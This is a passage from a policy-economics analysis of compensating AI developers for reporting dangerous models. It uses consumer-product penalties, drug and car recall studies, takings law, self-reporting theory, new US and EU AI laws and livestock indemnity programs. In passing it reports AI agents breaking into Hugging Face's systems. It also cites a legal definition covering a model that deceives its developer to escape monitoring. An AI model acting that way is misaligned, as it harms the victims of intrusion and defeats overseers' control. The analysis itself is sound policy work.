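The CPSC imposed only 59 civil penalties from 2010 through 2019, about six a year, while it coordinated 259 voluntary recalls in fiscal year 2019 alone. Most of those companies may have reported on time, but the figures suggest that a late report carried a modest risk of punishment. The largest recent penalties are substantial for the companies involved. They would mean much less to a leading AI developer, as a comparison with the hypothetical model's income of about $4.1 million a day makes clear:

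| Company and product | What happened before the recall | Penalty | Equivalent in the hypothetical model's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peloton, treadmills (2023) | More than 150 reports of people pulled under the machine, including a child's death | $19.065 million | Under 5 days |
| Johnson Health Tech, treadmills (2026) | At least 874 reports of sudden speed changes or stops, 71 of them with injuries | $16.875 million | About 4 days |
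| Gree, dehumidifiers (2023) | Reports of fires and tests that revealed defects | $91 million, including restitution | About 22 days |

Peloton's penalty also covered the sale of treadmills it had already recalled, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023).

Johnson Health Tech changed its production twice in 2021 to reduce the danger, so it clearly knew something was wrong, but it told the CPSC nothing until 2022 (CPSC, *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*, 2026, covering March 2018 to October 2022). The company had been fined twice before, once over treadmills made around 2000 (CPSC, *Johnson Health Tech Co. and Horizon Fitness Inc. to Pay $500,000 Penalty*) and once over other exercise machines (CPSC, *Johnson Health Tech Agrees to Pay $3 Million Civil Penalty*, 2015). Those fines evidently did not change its habits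 enough. Feldman (2026) wrote in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* that the CPSC now seeks compliance monitors where fines alone are insufficient. Johnson must appoint a safety official and submit sworn reports for three years.

The reporting duty also applies to individual managers, and prosecutors recently enforced it against two of them. Charley Loh and Simon Chu ran Gree USA, which imported dehumidifiers from its Chinese namesake. By September 2012 they had several reports that the machines could catch fire. They kept selling the machines and did not tell the CPSC for at least six months, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. The recalls of Gree machines list more than 450 fires, though other companies had sold most of those machines.

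In November 2023 a jury convicted Chu and Loh of conspiracy and failure to report, but acquitted them of wire fraud. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40. Courthouse News reported that prosecutors had asked for up to ten years each. Both men appealed, according to the law firm Cooley's note *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025). Another importer, Royal Sovereign, received an $8 million criminal fine for wilfully failing to report dangerous air conditioners, according to Peters & Peters' *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report* (2026).

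Prison may deter AI executives more than fines do, because a fine can become trivial as a company grows. Suppose the invented developer hides a danger for six months and earns $750 million in that time. A fine of $17 million would take about 2 percent of the gain, even if detection were certain. But Gree's executives went to prison almost 13 years after they learned of the fires, and prosecutors had to prove what they knew. A deliberate cover-up leaves emails and test reports as evidence, but an executive who honestly thought a test result was ambiguous would be much harder to convict.

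Penalties also depend on the agency that pursues them. The president dismissed the CPSC's three Democratic commissioners in May 2025, and a resignation in August left the agency with only one member, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions*. The CPSC says it issued a record 542 recalls and warnings in 2025, but former staff members fear that the agency is weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*. The number of recalls isn't enough to judge whether they are right, because it leaves out defects that nobody reported.

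### Whether costs delay reports and recalls

Research on drugs and cars suggests that companies act more slowly when the news is bad for them. In 2015 Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic examined about 1.6 million reports that manufacturers filed on serious, unexpected side effects, comparing the date the company learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report. About 10 percent missed the 15-day deadline, and reports of deaths were late more often than others. This difference does not prove concealment, because companies may need longer to check the facts of a death, although the rule gives them no extra time to do so.

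In *Hiding in the Herd*, from 2022, Mukherjee and colleagues analyzed more than 3,000 American car recalls between 1966 and 2013. Almost three quarters came in clusters, in which one company's recall was followed by a series of others. The first company's share price fell more than those of the companies that followed. This pattern suggests that manufacturers delay a recall until a competitor has issued one and drawn the attention, although shared suppliers could also explain the clusters.

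In *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (2017), Eilert and colleagues studied car recalls that followed federal investigations. Companies generally took longer to recall cars with more severe defects, although investors punished delay. Severe defects may be harder to diagnose, but delay also does the most harm in those cases.

None of this research measures what would happen if the government paid, but it suggests that a legal duty does not fully remove the financial motive for delay. The clustering result is the most worrying for AI because there are only a few leading developers, and each may prefer to let a competitor announce a dangerous ability first.

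### The canners and the pajama makers

Companies have occasionally asked the public to share their losses, especially when they could argue that the government had led them to take the risk. In October 1969 federal officials announced a ban on cyclamate, an artificial sweetener that the FDA had listed as generally recognized as safe. Eight of 240 rats had developed bladder tumors in a study commissioned by Abbott Laboratories, the main manufacturer. The ban left fruit canners with diet products they could not sell as planned. One of them, California Canners and Growers, sought compensation in the Claims Court and lost in the 1980s, even though it had relied on the FDA's list.

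Makers of children's sleepwear had a stronger moral case for compensation. The government set strict flammability standards for their products in 1971 and 1974, and many makers met them by treating the fabric with a flame retardant called Tris. In 1975 new information indicated that Tris could cause cancer. Some companies stopped using it and others did not. The CPSC banned Tris-treated sleepwear in April 1977.

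In 1978 Congress passed a bill that would have let the companies recover their losses through the Court of Claims, but President Carter refused to sign it. In his message, printed in the Congressional Record (1978), he argued that producers are responsible for the safety of what they sell, and that the government might have to pay each time a material used to meet a federal standard turned out to be hazardous. He also objected that the bill could reward companies that had kept selling Tris after they knew or should have known of the danger. The courts would have had to determine each company's liability, without regard to the profits it had made on Tris.

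Carter's general argument is weaker than his specific ones. The flammability standards did not require Tris, but they pushed companies toward chemical treatment, and the public wanted the fire protection. A better bill could have met the objection about knowledge by requiring timely notice or by paying only for clothes made before the 1975 findings. It could also have subtracted earlier profits from the payments. In December 1982, President Reagan signed a law that allowed the companies to bring their claims.

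The sleepwear makers had to wait more than five years after the ban before they could even file a claim. Compensation granted that late can't have encouraged anyone to report the danger in 1975. It also gives companies a reason to spend money on lobbying, since Congress treated the canners and the sleepwear makers differently even though their losses were similar. An AI developer could make the Tris argument if its model became dangerous because of something a regulator had told it to do, and a compensation statute should specify in advance whether that affects payment.

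### Dangers that have not yet hurt anyone

Most of the CPSC's cases begin with visible accidents. Peloton's customers knew that the treadmill had pulled them under, and they could complain to the agency themselves. The CPSC also learns of hazards from hospital injury reports, according to GAO. A company that hides such a defect has to expect evidence to accumulate outside its control, which makes the threat of a penalty credible.

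Some AI dangers resemble this. When an agent breaks into a company's computers, as in the attack on Hugging Face, the victim can notice, investigate and name the culprit. For these dangers, a duty to report, with large penalties for failing to do so, might be enough without compensating developers.

A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is different, because that ability may cause no accidents before the first attack. Until that attack, there would be no equivalent of the 874 complaints about Johnson's treadmills, and the main evidence may be test results in the developer's own files.

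Regulators have acted on invisible dangers before, removing both cyclamate and Tris from the market because of laboratory findings, without waiting for doctors to trace a cancer to either. But outside scientists could buy pajamas treated with Tris and test the chemical themselves. Outside researchers can test an AI model that is on sale, though its safeguards may hide what it can do, and they cannot test a model that the company uses only internally.

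Drug law relies less on visible injuries because it makes companies run trials before they can sell a drug, and sometimes afterward. If the FDA had not required a trial of Makena, its maker would have had little reason to pay for one that could end the product. An American AI developer in 2026 faces no comparable general requirement. If Congress copied only the duty to report and the penalties, the company in the invented case could stay within the law by declining to run the test its engineer proposed.

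## How payment changes the decision to test and report

The engineer in the invented case has proposed a test that could cost the company $1.5 billion. Whether the company runs it, and what it does with a bad result, depends partly on the compensation or penalties the law provides. Economists have studied such decisions mostly in cases involving land, pollution and consumer products. Their results can be combined well enough to estimate how large a payment would have to be and what harm it might do.

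### The economic case against compensation

Suppose a landowner knows that the state may soon need a plot for a road. If the state will pay the full value of whatever stands there, the owner can safely build an expensive house, and the public may end up paying for a house that it then demolishes. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) shows that if the government's choice of land does not depend on how owners use it, paying nothing is efficient but paying full value is not. Owners who expect no payment take the possible road into account before they build.

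Blume and colleagues found that when investors can influence the government's decision, neither full payment nor zero payment is generally efficient, because of moral hazard. AI developers have this influence because their choices about training data, safeguards and security affect how dangerous a model is, and therefore how likely officials are to withdraw it.

Economists disagree about whether compensation distorts investment. *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* (Miceli, 2007) concludes that the compensation rule doesn't affect how much landowners invest when they themselves authorize how much land the government acquires. That describes an AI developer poorly, because the developer doesn't vote on its own withdrawal order and would pay only a small share of the taxes that fund its compensation.

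The argument against payment applies beyond land. A company that builds a factory accepts the risk that customers will lose interest in its product, and nobody expects the state to cover the loss. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that the risk of a change in government policy is similar in many respects, so the government should usually leave people to deal with it through the market. In *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action* (Kaplow, 1992), he added private insurance to the analysis and concluded that government relief is inefficient even if insurance itself encourages carelessness, because relief shields people from some of the effects of their own actions.

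Later scholars came to accept relief in some settings, as Masur and Nash (2010) noted in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*. They asked whether private markets could spread the risk of legal change well enough to make relief unnecessary. Markets probably could not do so for AI models, because an insurer offering $1.5 billion of cover against a withdrawal order would know far less about the model than its developer, and the developers keenest to buy would be those with the most worrying models.

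Kaplow's argument is a good reason not to reimburse a developer merely because it made a risky investment. But a developer that has built a model may know something about the model that the government does not, and the best reason to pay the developer is to get that information.

### When a developer reports a known danger

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) studied laws that give a smaller penalty to people who confess. Suppose the fine for a hidden offense is $2,000 and the chance of getting caught is 40 percent. An offender who stays silent pays $800 on average, so one who cares only about the average will confess if the fine for confessing is $800 or less. Setting that fine at $800 doesn't weaken deterrence, because offenders pay the same on average either way. The state also saves the expense of investigating people who confess.

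For an AI developer, the main penalty for confessing is the withdrawal order itself. Suppose the invented developer has tested its model, knows that it is dangerous, and has told nobody. Four quantities determine what it should do if it cares only about money:

- *V* is the income it will earn if the model stays on the market.
- *p* is the chance that someone else discovers the danger.
- *F* is the penalty for having concealed it.
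- *C* is the payment to a developer that reports.

If the developer reports, it loses *V* and receives *C*. If it stays silent, it has a chance of 1 − *p* of keeping *V*. Otherwise it loses *V* and pays *F*. When the government pays only developers that report, the developer does better by reporting if

*C* ≥ (1 − *p*)*V* − *pF*

Suppose *V* is $1.5 billion, *p* is 40 percent and *F* is $500 million. A developer that stays silent has a 60 percent chance of keeping $1.5 billion, worth $900 million on average, and a 40 percent chance of paying $500 million, which costs $200 million on average. Silence is therefore worth $700 million, and the payment must be at least that much. Kaplow and Shavell's rule gives the same answer. With a $700 million payment, a developer that reports loses $800 million of its $1.5 billion. A developer that stays silent has a 40 percent chance of losing $2.0 billion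 (the $1.5 billion plus the $500 million), which is also an average loss of $800 million.

Paying developers that conceal a danger makes honesty more expensive to buy. A developer that stays silent then collects *C* if someone discovers the danger, so the condition becomes

*C* ≥ *V* − *pF*/(1 − *p*)

In the example, the payment must reach about $1.167 billion. A timely-notice condition like the one in pesticide law, if it worked, would therefore reduce the necessary payment by about $467 million. The Takings Clause contains no such condition, so if a deletion order is a taking, the developer can generally claim market value whether it reported the danger or hid it.

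Without any payment, the developer reports only if *p* is at least *V*/(*V* + *F*), or 75 percent here. The government could instead raise the penalty. At a 40 percent chance of discovery, a penalty of $2.25 billion would make payment unnecessary. This table gives the smallest payment that would produce a report, assuming that developers which conceal a danger get nothing:

| Chance of discovery | Penalty of $1 million | Penalty of $500 million | Penalty of $1.0 billion |
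|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.35 billion | $1.30 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 40% | $900 million | $700 million | $500 million |
| 75% | $374 million | None | None |

Penalties have little effect on the payment when discovery is unlikely. In the top row, even a billion-dollar penalty reduces the payment by only about $100 million. Raising the chance of discovery from 10 to 40 percent reduces the payment by at least $450 million, whatever the penalty.

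Nobody knows the value of *p*, and it must vary a great deal, since outsiders can examine a model that is on sale but not one that the developer uses only internally. How much official testing raises *p* depends on how well the tests work. If a regulator examines half of all models and its test detects the danger four times out of five, *p* is 40 percent.

The developer can usually estimate *p* better than the regulator can. Kaplow and Shavell mention that some people fail to report because they know from their own circumstances that they are unlikely to be caught. If the government sets the payment at $700 million because it thinks *p* is 40 percent, a developer that puts *p* at 10 percent will still stay silent, because silence is worth $1.3 billion to it. The payment therefore mostly leads developers to report dangers that had a fair chance of being discovered anyway. To learn of the best-hidden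 dangers, the government would have to pay nearly the full value of the model or find a way to look for them itself.

### Payment and the decision to build

A payment large enough to encourage reporting may also encourage developers to build models they should not build. Suppose that before training, the invented developer sees a 50 percent chance that its model will be dangerous enough for officials to withdraw. Without compensation, the developer's expected income is $750 million, and the model costs $1 billion. If income is a fair measure of the model's value to society, the developer should not build it.

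Compensation adds half of *C* to the expected income, so any payment above $500 million makes the project profitable. At $700 million, the developer expects to gain $100 million. The public pays $350 million on average for a project that wastes $250 million.

That calculation describes an honest developer, one that would report the danger even without payment. A developer willing to hide the danger also expects to gain $100 million, but it would build the model even without payment, because the chance of getting away with concealment is worth $700 million to it, as much as the payment. A payment set at the minimum needed for a report therefore makes the gamble more attractive only to honest developers. This weakens the moral hazard objection but doesn't remove it, because a government would not want to make recklessness profitable for honest developers either.

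A higher penalty for concealment improves both decisions. If *F* doubles to $1.0 billion, the payment needed to get a developer to report falls to $500 million. At that level, honest and dishonest developers both only break even on the project.

The match is exact only because the example puts the chance of withdrawal at 50 percent. At 40 percent, the project's expected income would be $900 million without compensation, which is less than its cost, and $1.1 billion with a $500 million payment, which is more. If the chance is below one in three, the project is worth building even without compensation, so the payment doesn't change the decision to build. Leading developers probably believe that most of their models fall below that threshold.

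For such developers, moral hazard is more likely to affect how carefully they build a model than whether they build it. Suppose an extra $50 million of safety work would reduce the chance of withdrawal by 10 percentage points. If an honest developer expects no compensation, the work reduces its expected loss by $150 million. With a payment of $700 million, the developer still loses $800 million from a withdrawal, so the work reduces its expected loss by $80 million and is still worth doing. With a payment of $1.167 billion, the reduction falls to $33 million, which is less than the work costs, so the developer does better by skipping it. A rule that leaves the developer with a substantial loss can therefore encourage reporting without making the developer careless.

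### The incentive not to test

A developer can also avoid finding out whether its model is dangerous. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines companies that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that tests can publish good results and hide bad ones. Customers become suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or never tested. Under mandatory disclosure, a company loses sales if it finds a bad result, so fewer companies test.

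Forcing companies to disclose test results can discourage testing and so leave the public with less information, including less good news about safe products. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on the circumstances. They added that if the government could control testing perfectly, it should require disclosure, because the requirement would no longer discourage testing.

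The weak incentive to test is a bigger problem for AI models. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, a test is always worth something to the company, even when disclosure is mandatory, because the company can adjust its price to the result. If demand is linear, the company gains half of what society gains from the information. But a bad result for an AI model may end its sales, and then adjusting the price cannot help.

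Return to the invented developer with *C* at $500 million and *F* at $1.0 billion. There is a 50 percent chance that its finished model is dangerous. Suppose that the law does not punish a developer for a danger it did not know about, but does not compensate it either if someone else finds the danger. The choices then look like this:

| What the developer does | Expected income |
|---|---|
| Does not test | $1.2 billion |
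| Tests, and reports any danger | $1.0 billion |
| Tests, and hides any danger | $1.0 billion |
| Does not test, but faces the same penalty as a developer that hid the danger | $1.0 billion |

There is a 20 percent chance that the untested model is dangerous and someone discovers this, which would end its income. Its expected income is therefore 80 percent of $1.5 billion, or $1.2 billion. Testing would lower the developer's expected income by $200 million, not counting the price of the test, so the developer would refuse even a free test. Heavier penalties for developers that know of a danger would make testing even less attractive.

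A larger payment could solve this, but it would have to reach (1 − *p*)*V*, or $900 million, because the developer's alternative is now to stay ignorant, which carries no penalty. The last row of the table shows a cheaper solution, in which the law treats a developer that should have tested like one that knew the result. Not testing then no longer protects the developer from the penalty. But it is hard to prove what the developer should have done. A careful company may miss a strange new ability that a court may find obvious in hindsight.

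Requiring the test directly is simpler. A regulator can easily see that a test report is missing, but it may never learn of a hidden danger. A guaranteed $200 million penalty for a missing report costs a developer as much on average as a $1 billion penalty that it has only a 20 percent chance of paying. The government could also offer $200 million, plus the cost of the test, to every developer that tests, but it would then pay developers of safe models as well as dangerous ones.

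A testing rule covers only the dangers it names. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. A developer could run every test on an official list without testing the ability that worries its engineer. It could also put little effort into a required test and miss a dangerous skill, since a model may reveal one only after weeks of probing. Testers who do not work for the developer, and who can choose some of their own questions, would make both kinds of evasion harder.

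### Liability, reputation and other assumptions

The figures above leave out lawsuits by victims. Let *L* be the damages that the developer should expect to pay, on average, if the dangerous model stays on sale. The reporting condition becomes

*C* ≥ (1 − *p*)(*V* − *L*) − *pF*

Suppose the model adds a 1 percent chance of an attack that does $100 billion of harm. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, *L* would be $1 billion. With a 40 percent chance of discovery and a $500 million penalty, the payment needed to get the developer to report would fall from $700 million to $100 million. But a company can't pay more than it has. If the developer's assets total $20 billion, *L* is only $200 million and the necessary payment is $580 million. Liability therefore encourages reporting least when the possible harm is greatest.

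The effect of disclosure rules also depends on the kind of liability. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell found that disclosure rules then make no difference to customers, who know they will be compensated. Strict liability also applies to developers that never tested, so they gain less by staying ignorant. Under *negligence*, a company pays only if it was careless. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, companies take proper care and avoid liability, and the problem with disclosure rules remains.

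That result assumes that "care" means care in making the product. A court could also decide that releasing an untested model is careless in itself, which would give developers a reason to test. But if the damages depend heavily on what the company knew, a record of a bad test result could increase what it owes, and its lawyers may advise against creating one. The customers in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis are also the people who suffer the harm, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model, so they cannot protect themselves by refusing to buy it.

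Reputation can lower or raise the payment needed to get a developer to report. Suppose customers would take $1.0 billion of other business away from a developer caught hiding a danger, but only $100 million from one that reported it. The payment needed would fall from $700 million to $400 million. If reporting instead drove away $600 million of business while rivals with similar models said nothing, the payment would rise to $900 million. The second case resembles that of the car makers whose share prices fell furthest because they announced a recall first.

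The calculation also assumes that discovery comes immediately. If it comes halfway through the year, the developer will already have earned $750 million, and the payment needed for a report rises to $1.0 billion. A penalty that included the income earned since the developer learned of the danger would bring the payment back to $700 million. For a deletion order, *V* has to include the $200 million that internal use is worth, which raises the necessary payment from $700 million to $820 million.

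A promise of payment influences developers only to the extent that they believe it. If they think there is a 70 percent chance that the government will pay, it must promise $1 billion to have the same effect as a guaranteed $700 million. Pesticide makers, who need a special appropriation from Congress to be compensated, would probably put the chance much lower.

Penalties raise a different problem when tests are unreliable. Kaplow and Shavell observed that when a scheme works perfectly, everyone with something to confess does so, and the only people who pay the penalty for concealment are those whom examiners have wrongly accused. An AI regulator that relies on disputed tests should therefore hesitate to make the penalty ruinous, even though a higher *F* looks attractive in the formula. The regulator should at least have to prove that the developer knew of the danger or deliberately avoided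 the test.

Prison is the usual answer when a company cannot pay a large enough fine. Kaplow and Shavell showed that the threat of prison can strengthen a reporting scheme at little cost, because people who report never serve the sentence. The threat also applies to the executives who decide whether to report. Without it, they may prefer to stay silent, since a report could end their careers this year and the problem might not be discovered until after they have left.

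### Reporting duties and penalties in late 2026

In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, the first American state law on the safety of the most advanced models. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in AGORA's database of AI laws. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

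Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as injury or death after someone steals the weights. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. A test showing that a model could help someone build a biological weapon is therefore not a reportable incident.

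Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

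These duties would probably catch the hypothetical developer if it found the danger before release and left it out of the published summary. They are much weaker if it finds the danger six months later, because the next public summary is due only with a new or substantially modified model. They also cover only assessments that the developer has carried out. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing dangerous capabilities, but each developer writes its own plan, and one that expects bad results can commit to less testing.

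New York gives developers less time to report incidents than California does. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The definition of an incident is almost the same as California's. Governor Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a law on safety plans and incident reports for advanced models.

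The EU's AI Act goes further on testing. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The Article 101 cap on fines, 3 percent of turnover for a company of this size, applies to breaches of these duties too.

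The next table applies these maximum fines to the invented developer, assuming that the chance of discovery is 40 percent, that worldwide turnover is $6 billion and, generously, that hiding the test result would break each law.

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine | Payment still needed for a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | $1 million per violation | $899.6 million |
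| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $899.6 million, or $898.8 million for a later violation |
| EU, AI Act | Without undue delay | 3% of turnover, here $180 million | $828 million |

With no penalty, the necessary payment would be $900 million, so the American fines hardly affect the calculation. California and New York had both considered larger fines. A California State Assembly analysis records that legislators reduced SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a similar cut in New York, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The larger fines would have made little difference to this developer either, because a $10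 million fine reduces the necessary payment by only $4 million.

The European fine is large enough to matter, but it is far below the $1.0 billion fine at which a $500 million payment would be enough. It also grows with the company's turnover rather than with what the company gains by hiding a particular danger.

Developers may still obey these laws for reasons the formula leaves out, including reputation, their employees' consciences and fear of stricter rules. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported that in August 2026 OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". A stricter duty on every developer can suit a company that expects to report anyway, because its rivals then have to report too.

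California's reporting duty proved narrow in its first serious test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. If the duty does not cover an attack on a real company, it would not cover a worrying laboratory result either.

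Recent policy work has focused on getting more information from developers. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Better checking raises *p* in the formula. Moses (2026) complains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers write most of the disclosures themselves and consistently understate the threats, and wants the law to make them accept more outside evaluators. Neither proposal would pay a developer that reports a danger.

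Whistleblower protection also raises *p*, the chance of discovery, at almost no public expense. Under SB 53, developers may not punish employees responsible for assessing critical risks if those employees warn the authorities, with reasonable cause, of a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. If these protections raised *p* from 10 to 40 percent, they would lower the payment needed for a report by about $450 million, even with a fine of only $1 million. But the legislature removed contractors from the protection, and they may do some of the most sensitive testing. New York dropped its own whistleblower provisions before the RAISE Act passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

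A whistleblower can do less about a test that was never run. The engineer in the invented case could report a suspicion to the authorities but would have no result to show them. Outside auditors with the power to run the test themselves would address this problem, but MultiState notes that neither state's law requires them. On September 18, 2026, Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors working inside the companies, and wider incident reporting. Moses gives the deadline as November 16. Even then, it would take new legislation to make developers let the auditors in.

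## What happened to reporting when owners were paid for destroyed property

No government is known to have paid an AI developer for reporting a danger. The closest evidence comes from other owners who learned something that could lead to the loss of their property. Farmers are the best studied of these owners, because they usually notice a sick animal before any official does, and reporting it can lead to the slaughter of the whole herd.

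### Payment for culled animals

The US Department of Agriculture can order the destruction of animals to stop a disease. A 2002 statute sets the payment at fair market value, less any other compensation the owner receives for the same loss (Gramig, Horan and Wolf, 2008, *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection*). In practice the department pays the price of a healthy animal even for a sick one, so that farmers will call a vet at the first sign of trouble. It does not pay for income the farmer loses while the barns are empty, so farmers still have a reason to keep disease out. For an egg producer that loss is considerable, since new hens may need 20 weeks before they lay.

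Paying owners for destroyed property encourages reporting well when a disease is impossible to hide. The current strain of bird flu kills nearly every infected bird, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza (HPAI) Outbreak in Poultry, 2022-Present* (2025), so a farmer who doesn't report an outbreak will soon lose nearly the whole flock and receive no payment. An AI developer that doesn't report a dangerous model can keep selling it, so persuading developers to report may require paying them a much larger share of their property's value than poultry farmers need.

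### Scrapie, 1952 to 1992

Scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, is a closer parallel because an infected ewe can look healthy for months or years. A farmer who suspects she is infected can send her to the slaughterhouse instead of reporting her. For 41 years the Department of Agriculture offered to pay for infected sheep. The maximum for a registered (pedigree) animal was $75 until the mid-1970s and then $90. From 1979 the department paid two-thirds of the animal's appraised value, up to $300.

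Kuchler and Hamm (2000), in *Animal disease incidence and indemnity eradication programs*, used these changes to measure how farmers responded. They divided each year's maximum payment by the price of slaughter lambs, which they used as a proxy for a ewe's value to a farmer who kept her. They compared this ratio with the number of confirmed scrapie cases, assuming that farmers expected last year's ratio to continue and adjusted gradually.

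When the ratio rose by 1 percent, confirmed cases rose by about 1.75 percent in the next year and by 3.39 percent once farmers had fully adjusted, which took nearly two years. At that rate, a 10 percent increase in payments would lead to about 18 percent more cases at first and 38 percent more eventually.

Those figures are for years when the government did not require whole flocks to be killed. From 1957 to 1964 and again from 1976 to 1982, a farmer who reported one infected sheep could lose his whole flock, and so could the farmer who had sold him the sheep. As one would expect, the first-year response was a little weaker in those periods, at 1.55 percent, but chance could plausibly explain so small a difference.

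In fiscal year 1993 the department replaced the program with a voluntary certification scheme and offered farmers one last payment. Confirmed cases more than doubled that year, then fell by more than half the next. A disease that takes months or years to appear does not double and halve that quickly, so farmers must have looked harder, or reported animals they would otherwise have kept or sold.

The main statistical result is weaker evidence than this episode. It rests on a single national series of about 40 annual counts, and the official payment changed only a few times in that period. Cases rose for more than a decade after the large increase in the payment, and some of that rise could be a real spread of the disease. Kuchler and Hamm also counted only confirmed cases, so they could not distinguish farmers who searched harder from farmers who already knew of cases and began reporting them,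 though either response would be welcome in AI policy.

Applying the 1.75 percent figure to AI would be a mistake, because it is an average over many farmers deciding about animals worth a few hundred dollars at most. There are few leading AI developers, and a board with $1.5 billion at stake would take legal advice and probably negotiate with the regulator before reporting anything.

Kuchler and Hamm considered whether a high enough payment might lead farmers to breed infected sheep for the money. They thought this unlikely because even scientists did not know how scrapie spread. AI developers, however, know how to train a model and could deliberately make one dangerous. If the payment exceeded the cost of doing so, they could profit by creating dangerous models that nobody would otherwise have built.

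According to their analysis, a fall in reports is good news only if the payment has held steady or risen. If a government cuts the payment and then receives fewer reports, dangers may have gone unreported.

### One payment for two purposes

The scrapie program needed farmers to report infection, but a government also wants them to prevent it through *biosecurity*, which includes disinfecting equipment and keeping wild birds away from feed. Gramig and colleagues built a mathematical model of a farmer who first decides how much to spend on biosecurity and later, if the herd becomes infected, whether to report it. In the model, the government cannot observe the farmer's efforts, and it learns of the infection only if the farmer reports it or an inspector finds it.

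Suppose a farm earns $1 million a year and spends $50,000 of it on biosecurity. If the state covered every loss from an infection, including income lost while the barns were empty, the farmer would have $1 million in a year with disease and $950,000 in a year without it. The farmer would then have no financial reason to spend the $50,000. A smaller payment restores the reason to prevent infection but weakens the reason to report it. Gramig and colleagues concluded that the government needs two instruments and that American policy had relied on one.

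The first instrument Gramig and colleagues propose is a penalty for farmers whom inspectors catch hiding an infection. It has to be large enough that reporting is the better choice however far the disease has spread. Because the penalty gives farmers a reason to report, the payment can be used to encourage precautions. The government would pay more when inspectors find few infected animals, because that suggests the farmer was careful, and less when they find many. American payments instead grow with the number of animals destroyed. Gramig and colleagues suggest that, without a penalty for failing to report, such payments could give farmers a reason to let animals become infected.

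They make an exception for diseases such as bird flu, which can spread through even a well-run farm. The number of sick animals is then a poor measure of the farmer's efforts, so a low payment would mostly punish farmers for bad luck. The same is true for AI developers when a model has a dangerous ability that even a careful developer didn't expect.

After outbreaks of swine fever and foot-and-mouth disease, Belgium and the Netherlands stopped paying for animals that were already dead and began paying only part of the value of sick ones. A farmer who waits to report therefore loses money as the disease spreads, even if no inspector proves concealment.

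Gramig and colleagues did not test their model on farm records, so it explains how the incentives interact but doesn't measure how strongly farmers respond. They also assume that only one person, the farmer, knows the truth. That assumption fits an AI developer poorly, because dozens of employees may know about a dangerous test result and any of them could report it. A penalty for silence is therefore more credible than on a farm, and the company's files give inspectors better evidence of effort than a count of sick animals does.

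### Bird flu and the biosecurity audits

The best recent evidence on adding conditions to a payment comes from poultry. During the bird flu outbreak of 2014 and 2015, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the branch of the Department of Agriculture that handles animal disease, paid owners in full whether or not they had a biosecurity plan. It has tightened the conditions three times since, as the Federal Register's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024) recounts:

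| In force from | What a large poultry farm must do to qualify for payment |
|---|---|
| February 2016 | Declare that it had a biosecurity plan and was following it when the disease appeared |
| 2018 | Also let a state agency check the plan and its paperwork at least every two years |
| December 31, 2024 | Also, after an infection, pass an inspection in person before restocking and a video inspection every six months. A farm near an infected one must pass a video inspection before bringing in birds |

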